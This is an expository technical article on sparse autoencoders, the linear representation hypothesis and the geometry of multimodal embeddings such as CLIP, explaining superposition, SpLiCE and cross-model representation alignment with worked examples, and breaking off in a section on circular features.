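# The linear representation hypothesis and group-sparse autoencoders for multimodal embeddings

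## Joint embedding spaces and sparse autoencoders

A joint embedding space is a vector space into which a model maps inputs of several kinds, such as photographs, sentences and sound recordings, so that inputs with matching content lie close together. Each kind of data is called a modality, and the list of numbers the model produces for an input is called its embedding. People can use these spaces to search a photo library with a typed phrase, and many systems that answer questions about images use them to represent the image. The embeddings are hard to interpret because their individual numbers are unlabeled. A common version of CLIP, the best-known image–text model, produces 512 such numbers for each photograph.

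According to the linear representation hypothesis, an embedding is approximately a sparse weighted sum of directions, each standing for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. On joint spaces, SAEs often learn directions that respond only to images or only to text, even though these spaces are meant to bring the two together. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) proposed training the SAE on matched pairs and pushing both members of a pair towards the same directions. Researchers disagree about whether the one-modality directions are a fault that needs fixing. Ordinary training may miss shared directions that exist, the one-modality directions may carry real information specific to images or to text, or the two modalities may use different directions for the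 same concept.

### Training on matched pairs

The usual measure of closeness in these spaces is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Researchers usually rescale every embedding to length one, which makes cosine similarity equal to the dot product.

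*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and its training task, which is to predict which caption goes with which image, over a dataset of 400 million pairs. CLIP has two separate encoders, one for images and one for text, that output vectors of the same size. A training step takes a batch of N matched pairs, with image embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and text embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and computes all N × N similarities. Only N of those belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss treats each row of that table as a multiple-choice question (which caption belongs to this image?) and each column as another (which image belongs to this caption?):

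$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The temperature τ is a learned number that sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity multiplies the exponential by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A true pair with a similarity of only 0.3 therefore adds almost nothing to the loss if the false pairs in the batch are at 0.1. The loss depends only on differences between similarities, because a constant added to all of them cancels from both fractions. True pairs therefore need to be closer together than false pairs, but not close in absolute terms.

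Three other models recur in the work on SAEs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, applied CLIP's loss to sound and text to build a CLAP model, and released 633,526 audio–text pairs for this purpose. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *SigLIP 2*, used a sigmoid loss that treats each image–text pairing in the batch as a separate yes-or-no classification, and added captioning and self-supervised objectives. Fini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) at Apple, in *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders*, trained AIMv2's image encoder by having a decoder predict successive image patches and words. Unlike the other two models, AIMv2 learns to match its inputs with text embeddings only in a later tuning stage.

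### Classification and retrieval

A model of this kind can sort images into classes using only the similarities between embeddings, without having seen a labelled example of any class. This is called zero-shot classification. For ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, the experimenter writes descriptions of each class on a template like "an image of a {class}" and embeds them with the text encoder. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, followed CLIP's recipe and generated about 80 descriptions per class. The average of a class's description embeddings, rescaled to length one, becomes the vector for that class. To classify a photograph, the experimenter embeds it with the image encoder and picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. In a comparison by Tschannen and colleagues,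 CLIP's ViT-B/16 model classifies 68.3 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly this way, and the SigLIP 2 model of the same size and resolution classifies 78.2 per cent correctly. Audio classification works the same way, with prompts such as "the sound of" followed by the class name.

Cross-modal retrieval uses no classes. The model takes a query in one modality, such as a caption, and ranks candidates in the other by their cosine similarity to it. Recall@k is the share of queries for which the right item is among the top k. Mean reciprocal rank, also common, averages one divided by the right item's position, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. Both scores depend heavily on the number of candidates. On COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, Tschannen and colleagues report a recall@1 for CLIP ViT-B/16 of 33.1 per cent for retrieving images from captions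 and 52.4 per cent for retrieving captions from images. Dhimoïla and colleagues report 71 per cent on the same collection for ViT-B/32, a coarser CLIP model, but their figure is higher because they drew candidates in batches of 256.

Both procedures later serve as tests of sparse codes, the short lists of active directions that an SAE produces. The experimenter replaces each embedding with its code and runs the same comparison. If a photograph and its caption activate no direction in common, their codes have a cosine similarity of zero, and classification and retrieval fail. Kaushik and colleagues use the scores as a proxy for how much of the match between modalities the decomposition preserves. They say they don't recommend using the codes as embeddings for these tasks.

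### The modality gap

Contrastive training doesn't mix the modalities. In CLIP and its relatives the image embeddings occupy one narrow cone of the space and the text embeddings another, a separation that Liang and colleagues described in 2022 and that now goes by the name of the modality gap. The simplest measure is the distance between the two averages:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}=\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\right\|$$

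For vectors of length one, this can range from 0 to 2. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 1.05 for SigLIP 2 on COCO. On LAION, a collection of image–text pairs from the web, the values were 0.72 and 1.08, respectively.

These distances are large for a space meant to align images with text, but they needn't hurt retrieval. Suppose every image embedding has an extra component +g along some direction, every text embedding has −g along it, and the rest of each vector is at right angles to that direction. Then every image–text dot product drops by the same amount, g², so no ranking changes. The measurements roughly fit this picture, since SigLIP 2 has the wider gap on COCO but also the better recall@1 in the 256-candidate setting, 0.81 against CLIP's 0.71. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) also reports that OpenCLIP models, which are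 open reimplementations of CLIP, can have quite different gaps despite similar retrieval scores. In one of its experiments, though, deliberately weakening the match between images and captions both widened the gap and degraded retrieval. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, with a small increase for the largest vision encoders, while zero-shot accuracy follows a different curve.

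The distance between the average image and text embeddings is a crude summary of the modality gap. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) points out that this distance is only a first moment, whereas the ease of telling images from texts also depends on the spread and shape of each cloud of embeddings. Two clouds with the same centre can still be perfectly distinguishable. Studies disagree about why the gap arises. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews work in which encoders with random weights already produce separate cones that training then fails to merge, as well as experiments that rule out initialisation as the cause, and concludes that a mechanistic understanding is still lacking.

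### Sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning is the older problem behind SAEs. Given many vectors $x$ in d dimensions, find a matrix $W$ with p columns, p much larger than d, such that every $x$ is close to $Wz$ for some $z$ with very few non-zero entries. The columns of $W$ are the dictionary. With more columns than dimensions, infinitely many different $z$ can give the same $x$, so the demand for sparsity does the choosing. Classical methods search for a good $z$ separately for every input. An SAE replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off:

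$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_0)+b\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b_0$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned vector $b_0$, the pre-encoding bias, from the input, takes the dot product of the result with each of the p rows of $W_{enc}$, and adds a learned offset $b$. The Top-K rule then keeps the K largest of the p results and sets the others to zero. This gives the sparse code $z$, whose coordinates are called latents. The second equation is the decoder. It multiplies each active latent by its dictionary direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), sums the results and adds $b_0$ back. Training adjusts all of these parameters to reduce the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ over the training set. It requires no labels, and the standard loss does not use information about modality or about which image goes with which caption.

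The pre-encoding bias $b_0$ subtracts what all the embeddings have in common, so the dictionary does not have to represent it. In a joint space, a single $b_0$ can equal the mean of the pooled data, but it cannot equal the means of both clouds, which lie 0.8 apart. For an accurate reconstruction, the latents therefore have to encode the remaining offset.

K and the expansion factor p/d determine the shape of an SAE. Kaushik and colleagues use an expansion factor of 16 on 512-dimensional embeddings, which gives 8,192 latents, and set K = 32, so less than half a per cent of the entries in each code are active. SAEs also commonly keep every dictionary direction at length one, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does for SAEs on vision models. Without this constraint, the network could double a direction and halve its latent without changing the output, so the size of a latent would mean little.

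A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Take a three-dimensional embedding of a photograph of a dog in the snow at dusk, $x=(0.8,\ 0.48,\ 0.36)$, which has length one, and a dictionary of four directions with invented labels:

- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- snow: (0, 1, 0)
- darkness: (0, 0, 1)
- winter night: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

If both biases are zero and the encoder rows equal the dictionary directions, the encoder computes four dot products: 0.8 for dog, 0.48 for snow, 0.36 for darkness and 0.576 for winter night. With K = 2, the code keeps dog and winter night, $z=(0.8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.576)$. The decoder returns 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.576 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 0.346, 0.461), and the reconstruction error is 0.134² + 0.101² ≈ 0.028. Without the fourth direction, the best pair would have been dog and snow, with an error of 0.36² ≈ 0.13. A large dictionary helps because it can include directions for frequent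 combinations, each of which saves a slot in the code.

If K is raised to 3, this encoder adds snow at 0.48 to a winter night that already contains snow. The second coordinate overshoots, and the error goes back up to 0.13. A trained encoder can learn to compensate, which is one reason for giving it its own weights. But whether the photograph is described as "snow and darkness" or "winter night" depends on the dictionary as much as on the photograph, and reconstruction error alone can't determine which description is right. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study of SAEs on language models, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each input its own direction, but would reveal no structure.

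Other SAEs differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay on.

- ReLU SAEs keep every positive value and add a penalty on the sum of the latents, which has the side effect of shrinking all of them towards zero.
- JumpReLU SAEs let a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise set it to zero.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the budget to a whole batch, so that a complicated input can use more than K latents and a simple one fewer.
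- Matryoshka SAEs train on several nested levels of detail at once, and the coarse levels have to reconstruct the input without help from the finer ones.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs pick one direction at a time and subtract its contribution before picking the next, which avoids the double-counted snow at the price of more computation.

Gao and colleagues preferred Top-K because it sets the number of active latents directly, with no penalty to tune, and because it reconstructed better than ReLU at equal sparsity. Top-K also reconstructs better than ReLU on CLIP. With about 20 active latents and an expansion factor of 8, Dhimoïla and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs explain 69 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, JumpReLU 74, Top-K and BatchTopK 78, and matching pursuit 86. With 50 active latents and an expansion factor of 64, Top-K reaches 84 per cent. Even a good SAE therefore leaves a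 sizeable part of the variance unexplained, and claims about its codes apply only to the part it reconstructs.

A latent is dead if no input in the test set activates it. Under Top-K, a latent receives a training signal from the reconstruction only when it is among the K selected, so one that stops being selected stops improving and may never activate again. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this to 7 per cent, even in an SAE with 16 million latents, by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error. Counts from different papers are hard to compare because the criteria differ. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens of text without an activation, while Kaushik and colleagues check 10,000 held-out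 pairs, a set small enough that a working latent for a rare concept can be counted as dead.

People accept these difficulties because a good code would let them read and edit an embedding. Besides listing the concepts in one photograph, they could find out what a classifier relies on. Kaushik and colleagues do this for a linear classifier that they train on CLIP embeddings to detect blonde hair. They name each dictionary direction after the word or phrase whose text embedding is most similar to it, and take the dot product of each direction with the classifier's weight vector. The directions with the largest values are the concepts that push an image towards the answer "blonde", and if one of them is a concept that shouldn't matter, the classifier is using a shortcut. To edit an embedding, one changes its code and decodes the result. In the toy case, setting the winter-night latent to zero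 leaves (0.8, 0, 0), a dog with no weather. In an example from Dhimoïla and colleagues that crosses modalities, one adds the embedding of the text "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a picture of a ruby, then looks for the image nearest to the result, which should be a sapphire.

Both uses assume that images and text represent a concept with the same direction. Naming a direction by its nearest phrase assumes that the direction means the same thing for images as for text, and the ruby turns into a sapphire only if the "blue" taken from the sentence matches "blue" in image embeddings.

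## What the linear representation hypothesis claims and what supports it

Naming a dictionary direction, or editing an embedding through its code, only makes sense if concepts combine in the embedding space in a simple way. The linear representation hypothesis (LRH) is the claim that they do. But the name covers at least three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others:

- Directions: changing one concept in an input, and nothing else, moves the embedding along the same line for every input.
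- Additivity: each concept contributes the same vector whatever else the input contains, and the embedding is the sum of these contributions.
- Sparsity: of the many concepts a model can represent, only a few contribute to any one embedding.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) separate directions from additivity in *Do vision models know that three is three?* Take two inputs z and z′ that differ in one concept only, say a red car and the same car in blue, and write f for the encoder:

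$$f(z')-f(z)=\alpha\,v$$

The direction claim holds if one vector v works for every such pair, with α free to vary. Additivity also requires α = 1. If changing the colour moves the embeddings of cars three times as far as those of balls, but in the same direction, then the change has a direction but doesn't add a fixed vector. Both claims are stronger than linear separability, which researchers test by training a linear classifier, or probe, on embeddings. A probe that separates red from blue needs only a plane between the red and blue embeddings, and the moves from red to blue can cross that plane at any angle.

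Additivity can also be uninformative, because every 512-dimensional embedding is a weighted sum of any 512 linearly independent directions. It says something specific about an embedding only if the contributions are fixed in advance or few in number, and sparse autoencoders rely on their being few.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, on which networks represent all features linearly, from a weak one, on which they represent some features linearly. Known non-linear features contradict the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a non-linear feature doesn't rule out that others are linear. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and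 the data for every claim. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. Probes on a network trained on Othello games identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

### Word vectors and word senses

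The first evidence came from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on the words that occur near it. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is near "queen", so the step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman". This is evidence for a gender direction and, because the steps also have similar lengths, for additivity in these words. The result is less general than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on one set of such analogies but under 30 per cent on a larger, more varied set.

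Analogies compare whole words and leave open what a single vector consists of. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) took up that question in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening, yet it has only one vector. They argued that this vector is a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had:

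$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}}+\alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}}+\alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}}+\cdots$$

They proved that, under a simple statistical model of how text drifts from topic to topic, each weight equals the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. If "tie" meant the piece of clothing in three quarters of its occurrences in a corpus, the clothing sense would have weight 0.75.

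To test this, they made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word with one invented token, trained a vector for the token and compared that vector with the predicted sum. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 for ten pairs and still above 0.7 for 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary. This test of additivity is cleaner than most because the experimenters knew the true components.

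Arora and colleagues then tried to recover the components without knowing them in advance. They ran a classical dictionary-learning algorithm on 300-dimensional word vectors and chose about 2,000 directions, with at most five active per word. For "tie", the active directions included one near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "scoreless" and "equaliser", and one near "wires" and "cables". When more active directions were allowed per word, the algorithm often added ones that matched no sense of the word. These results support sparsity as well as additivity, and an SAE does essentially the same thing as this algorithm. However, the proof doesn't carry over to CLIP. A word's vector is a sum over senses because training averages over all the contexts in which the word appears, while CLIP computes a photograph's embedding from that photograph alone.

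### Subspace, measurement and intervention

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave the direction claim its most cited formal treatment in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has a vector γ(y) for each word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to $e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)}$. For a concept W with two values, such as male and female, let Y(0) and Y(1) be two words that differ only in W. "King" and "queen" are such a pair. Park and colleagues then distinguish three versions of the hypothesis:

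- Subspace: for every such pair, the difference γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of one vector $\bar\gamma_W$.
- Measurement: a linear function of λ(x) gives the log-odds that the next word has one value of W or the other.
- Intervention: adding a vector $\bar\lambda_W$ to λ(x) makes one value of W more likely and leaves unchanged every concept that can vary independently of W.

Measurement follows from the subspace version in one line. Given that the next word is either Y(0) or Y(1), the normalising constants cancel:

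$$\log\frac{P(Y(1)\mid x)}{P(Y(0)\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(Y(1))-\gamma(Y(0))\big)=\alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma_W$$

The scale α can differ between "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman", but the direction used for reading is the same. The formula also shows that a vector added to change W must have a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$ and a dot product of zero with $\bar\gamma_Z$ for every independent concept Z. So the vector for changing a concept generally differs from the vector for reading it. SAEs also allow the two to differ, because their encoder and decoder have separate weights.

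Training doesn't determine the cosines between concept directions, because multiplying all the γ vectors by an invertible matrix, and all the λ vectors by its inverse transpose, changes those cosines but leaves every prediction the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product in which independent concepts are at right angles, and estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors. Under that inner product, the reading vector and the changing vector coincide. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the point and classifies versions of the LRH by which representations they treat as the same. CLIP allows fewer such transformations than a language model does, because it rescales every embedding to length one, and most matrices would change those lengths.

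Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA-2. For each pair of words, they compared the difference vector with the average difference vector of the concept's other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences lined up much better than those of random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Interventions also changed the model's predictions. For example, adding enough of the male-to-female vector to the embedding of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". These results support the claim that the model represents concepts as directions, but they have no bearing on sparsity. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theorems apply only to a model's last layer.

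That restriction doesn't matter for CLIP, because the embeddings of interest are the last layer. The same algebra applies, with captions in place of words. For an image embedding $x$ and two captions with embeddings $y_0$ and $y_1$, CLIP's log-odds between the captions are $x\cdot(y_1-y_0)/\tau$. If "a red car" and "a blue car" differ along the same line as "a red ball" and "a blue ball", the dot product of the image embedding with that direction separates red from blue in both cases. But repainting the red car blue need not move the image embedding along that line. To raise the log-odds of "a blue car", the change only needs a positive dot product with the direction from the red caption to the blue one.

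### More concepts than dimensions

CLIP's 512 dimensions have room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but the world contains more than 512 concepts. If every concept has its own direction, most of the directions must overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied networks that store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. This can work because the number of vectors that fit in a space almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with its dimension.

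A short calculation shows how much overlap costs. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For d = 512 that is 0.044. Suppose that an embedding is the sum of 32 random unit vectors, one for each active concept, all with strength 1. To read the strength of the first concept, take the dot product with its direction $w_1$:

$$w_1\cdot x=1+\sum_{j=2}^{32}w_1\cdot w_j$$

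Each of the 31 extra terms has a typical size of 0.044. Their signs are random, so they partly cancel, and their sum typically grows with the square root of their number, to about $0.044\times\sqrt{31}\approx0.25$. The reading is therefore $1\pm0.25$, where 0.25 is the typical error.

The disturbance depends on how many concepts are active together, not on how many the model can represent, so superposition works only when few concepts are active at once. With 128 active concepts, the disturbance would be half as large as the signal. With 512 it would be as large as the signal, and with all 8,192 latents in Kaushik and colleagues' SAE active, it would be four times as large.

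Even with only 32 active concepts, an encoder that simply took the 32 largest dot products would pick some wrong ones. The directions of the 8,160 inactive concepts also give readings of 0 ± 0.25, so about 190 of them will exceed 0.5 by chance, and the largest will be around 0.9. Better methods exist, and compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that Elhage and colleagues cite, shows that one can often recover a sparse vector exactly from a lower-dimensional projection of it, though this is impossible if the vector isn't sparse. A network can also learn directions that interfere less than random ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that in toy networks, the concepts that overlap tend to be ones that rarely occur together.

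Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn superposition on their own. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all five were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. This happens because, if each concept is active independently with probability p, the benefit of storing it is proportional to p, while two concepts interfere only when both are active, which has probability p². At p = 0.1 a given pair interferes one time in a hundred, and at p = 0.001 one time in a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that frequent or important concepts tend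 to get cleaner directions, while rare ones have to share.

These experiments show that directions, additivity and sparsity are compatible, and that gradient descent can find a representation that combines them. They don't show that CLIP uses such a representation, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. Elhage and colleagues do give a reason to expect directions in general, which is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept has a direction. CLIP's final embeddings have no next layer, but the contrastive loss uses them only in dot products, which are linear in each embedding, so the argument has some force there too.

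### Directions in image encoders

Sonthalia and colleagues directly tested the direction claim on 46 image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP models. Their concepts included number, age and attributes such as clean and dirty. For number, they used very different kinds of images, such as dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. Within each kind, they matched examples of "two" with examples of "three" to minimize the total distance between matched embeddings, which approximates changing only the number. They then measured the cosine between the difference in each pair's embeddings and the average difference for the other pairs.

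Within one kind of image, the CLIP model in the main comparison scored between 0.51 (dots) and 0.74 (fingers). When the direction was taken from one kind of image and tested on another, the scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.29. A SigLIP model scored higher, at 0.65 to 0.86 within kinds and 0.17 to 0.54 across them. Over all 46 models, the step from two to three beat a random baseline in every test within one kind of image but in only 47 per cent of the tests across kinds. The share across kinds was 18 per cent for dry and wet and 82 per cent for ancient and modern.

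Image encoders have concept directions, but many of them vary with the kind of image. For example, the directions for "three" in images of fingers and in images of digits are partly different. Models whose directions were more consistent within each kind of image also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds, so the differences may shrink as encoders improve. An SAE trained on an encoder with these differences could correctly learn several directions for what a person would call one concept.

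### SpLiCE

The first prominent attempt to write CLIP embeddings as sparse sums used no SAE at all. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, used the text encoder to make the dictionary. They began by asking when this ought to work. Imagine that an image and its caption both come from a list ω of concept strengths, together with incidental details ε, such as the lighting of a photograph or a choice between synonyms. Four conditions are then sufficient for a sparse decomposition:

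1. Only a few entries of ω are non-zero.
2. The encoders respond to ω and ignore ε.
3. The embedding is a linear function of ω.
4. An image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.

Condition 3 implies that the embedding of an image is $\sum_i\omega_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the embedding of an input that contains only concept i. Condition 4 implies that $c_i$ is also the text embedding of a word for concept i. The word embeddings can therefore serve as the dictionary, and condition 1 makes the code sparse. Bhalla and colleagues say that the conditions don't hold exactly. The modality gap contradicts condition 4, so before decomposing the embeddings they subtract the mean image embedding from the images and the mean word embedding from the words, and rescale the results to length one. It is disputed whether this is enough to give a concept the same direction in both modalities.

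They consider condition 3 critical and tested it by joining inputs. They put one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter, embedded the composite, and found the two weights that best reconstruct its embedding from those of the original images. For texts, they appended one caption to another. If CLIP is linear, both weights should be about a half. The weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45 on ImageNet, and 0.59 and 0.47 on COCO captions.

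The weights are close to what additivity predicts, but the weighted sums only partly reconstruct the joint embeddings. The best combination had a cosine similarity to the true joint embedding of 0.76 for ImageNet and 0.88 for captions. The squared cosine of a least-squares fit is the share of squared length that the fit accounts for, so the two original embeddings explain about 58 per cent of the composite image's embedding and 77 per cent of the joined caption's. Shrinking the images and adding blank space may explain some of the shortfall. But all image embeddings lie in one narrow cone, so two unrelated images would also have reconstructed part of the composite, and the published table does not include this baseline. The test gives moderate support for the additivity of whole inputs, but not of single concepts.

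The SpLiCE dictionary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions of a LAION dataset, after filtering out near-duplicates. No training is involved. For a centred image embedding z and a dictionary matrix C, the method solves

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

where the penalty on the sum of the weights keeps most of them at zero. Typical codes have 5 to 20 active concepts, each with a name from the start. Bhalla and colleagues excluded negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. There is no such thing as minus a tiger.

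The codes preserved much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, far more than codes over random directions or over a learned dictionary of the same size. Setting "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in the codes of celebrity portraits reduced zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88 to 69 per cent, but accuracy on gender only from 97 to 96. This is evidence that the word directions separate at least some concepts.

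SpLiCE lost the rest of the embedding. Its reconstructions were often no closer to the original embeddings, in cosine similarity, than reconstructions from 15,000 random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to condition 2, and suggest that CLIP also encodes non-semantic "noise" that no word describes. Part of the loss is probably semantic, though. Many ImageNet classes are species like the red-breasted merganser, which a dictionary of common one- and two-word phrases can't name, and adding the class names improved accuracy considerably. Either way, a fixed dictionary of words can't show that a CLIP embedding as a whole is a sparse sum. Learned dictionaries come closer, since the Top-K SAEs of Dhimoïla and colleagues explain about 80 per cent of the variance. But learned directions have no names attached, so there is no guarantee that a direction means something in both modalities.

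### Similarity between independently trained models

A different kind of evidence comes from comparing models that never shared any training. Huh and colleagues observed in 2024 that the stronger two models are, the more they agree about which inputs resemble each other, even if one processes images and the other text. They proposed that models are converging on a common representation of the world, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) argue in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that what the models have in common is the sparse linear structure of the LRH. They write the embedding of an object X as

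$$f(X)=A\,(Z\odot M)+\eta$$

Here Z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes X has, and it is the same for every model. The strengths M (which multiply Z entry by entry), the dictionary A and the noise η all depend on the model. The dot product of two embeddings then splits into three parts:

$$f(X_1)\cdot f(X_2)=\underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{shared}}M_{1i}M_{2i}}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\ne j}M_{1i}M_{2j}\,A_i\cdot A_j}_{\text{overlap of directions}}+\text{noise}$$

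If each object has K attributes of roughly equal strength, the signal approximately equals the fraction of attributes that the two objects share. An object's nearest neighbours are then those that share the most attributes with it, and they are the same in every model. Larger distances depend on A and M and can differ between models. This fits earlier findings that close neighbours match across models more reliably than overall geometry does.

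The proof assumes that the largest overlap between dictionary directions is small compared with 1/K, which isn't true at realistic sizes. Bangachev and colleagues use K = 64 and 16,384 directions for multimodal models, so 1/K is 0.016. But among that many unit vectors in 512 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.043 in absolute value (the Welch bound). Their conclusion may still hold, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which all the overlaps have the same sign. With random signs and equal strengths, the overlap term is about 0.044 regardless of K. Two objects that share 6 of 64 attributes have a signal of 0.09, which would still be distinguishable from the overlap term.

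The experiment used 24 models: six language models, six text embedders, six image encoders and six contrastive image–text models. The contrastive models each supply an image and a text embedding, for 30 representations in all. For each representation they trained a separate Top-K SAE on COCO, with K = 32 for text models, 64 for multimodal models and 128 for image models, and discarded latents active on more than 10 per cent of the data or on almost none of it. Then they drew 1,000 images with their captions, found each item's ten nearest neighbours under each representation, and counted how many neighbours two representations shared. About 1 per cent would be shared by chance. They averaged over ten such samples and repeated the comparison on the original embeddings.

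In most pairs of representations, the sparse codes agreed more than the original embeddings did. The gain was clearest between models of different modalities, and the few exceptions were mostly pairs within one modality. MAE image encoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches, had agreed unusually little with other models in the earlier work, but their sparse codes largely closed that gap.

This result is surprising because turning an embedding into a code discards information. If the discarded information were a random sample of the content, agreement should fall. The rise suggests that the discarded information is disproportionately specific to each model, and that a sparse sum captures what the models share, which supports additivity and sparsity together. But some of the gain could come from discarding the most frequently active latents, which may have a similar effect to subtracting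 the mean embedding. Bangachev and colleagues found that this subtraction also increases agreement between all pairs of models, so comparing the sparse codes with centred embeddings would be a stricter test.

They also found the best matching between the latents of two SAEs and measured the correlation between the codes. It exceeded the correlation for shuffled inputs by thousands of standard deviations. This rules out independence, as expected for two competent models of the same photographs, but the number of standard deviations doesn't measure how strong the match is.

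A third experiment examined the noise term. If noise comes from limited training data, it should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Bangachev and colleagues embedded common English words with language models and text embedders and found that agreement was higher for more frequent words and varied roughly linearly with one over the square root of frequency. The trend persisted when they restricted the test to a single part of speech or to words that every model treats as one token. This result makes the noise term plausible, but it would also fit a model in which the signal isn't linear.

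Each representation in these experiments had its own SAE and dictionary, and the main comparison measured only whether inputs with similar codes in one representation also had similar codes in the other. None of the experiments required two representations to use the same directions. For example, CLIP's image codes and text codes could give exactly the same neighbours even if their dictionaries had no directions in common.

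## Objections to the linear hypothesis and to sparse autoencoders as evidence for it

Most direct tests of the LRH examine a few concepts that the experimenters chose in advance. The evidence that whole embeddings are sparse sums comes mainly from SAEs, which assume the structure they are used to confirm. Sceptics argue that some concepts aren't single directions, and that an SAE would return a plausible dictionary even if the embeddings weren't sparse sums.

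### Circular features

The days of the week repeat in a cycle, which no single direction can represent. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such features in the activations (the vectors computed at intermediate layers) of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the dictionary directions of SAEs by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the shape of the result. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order.

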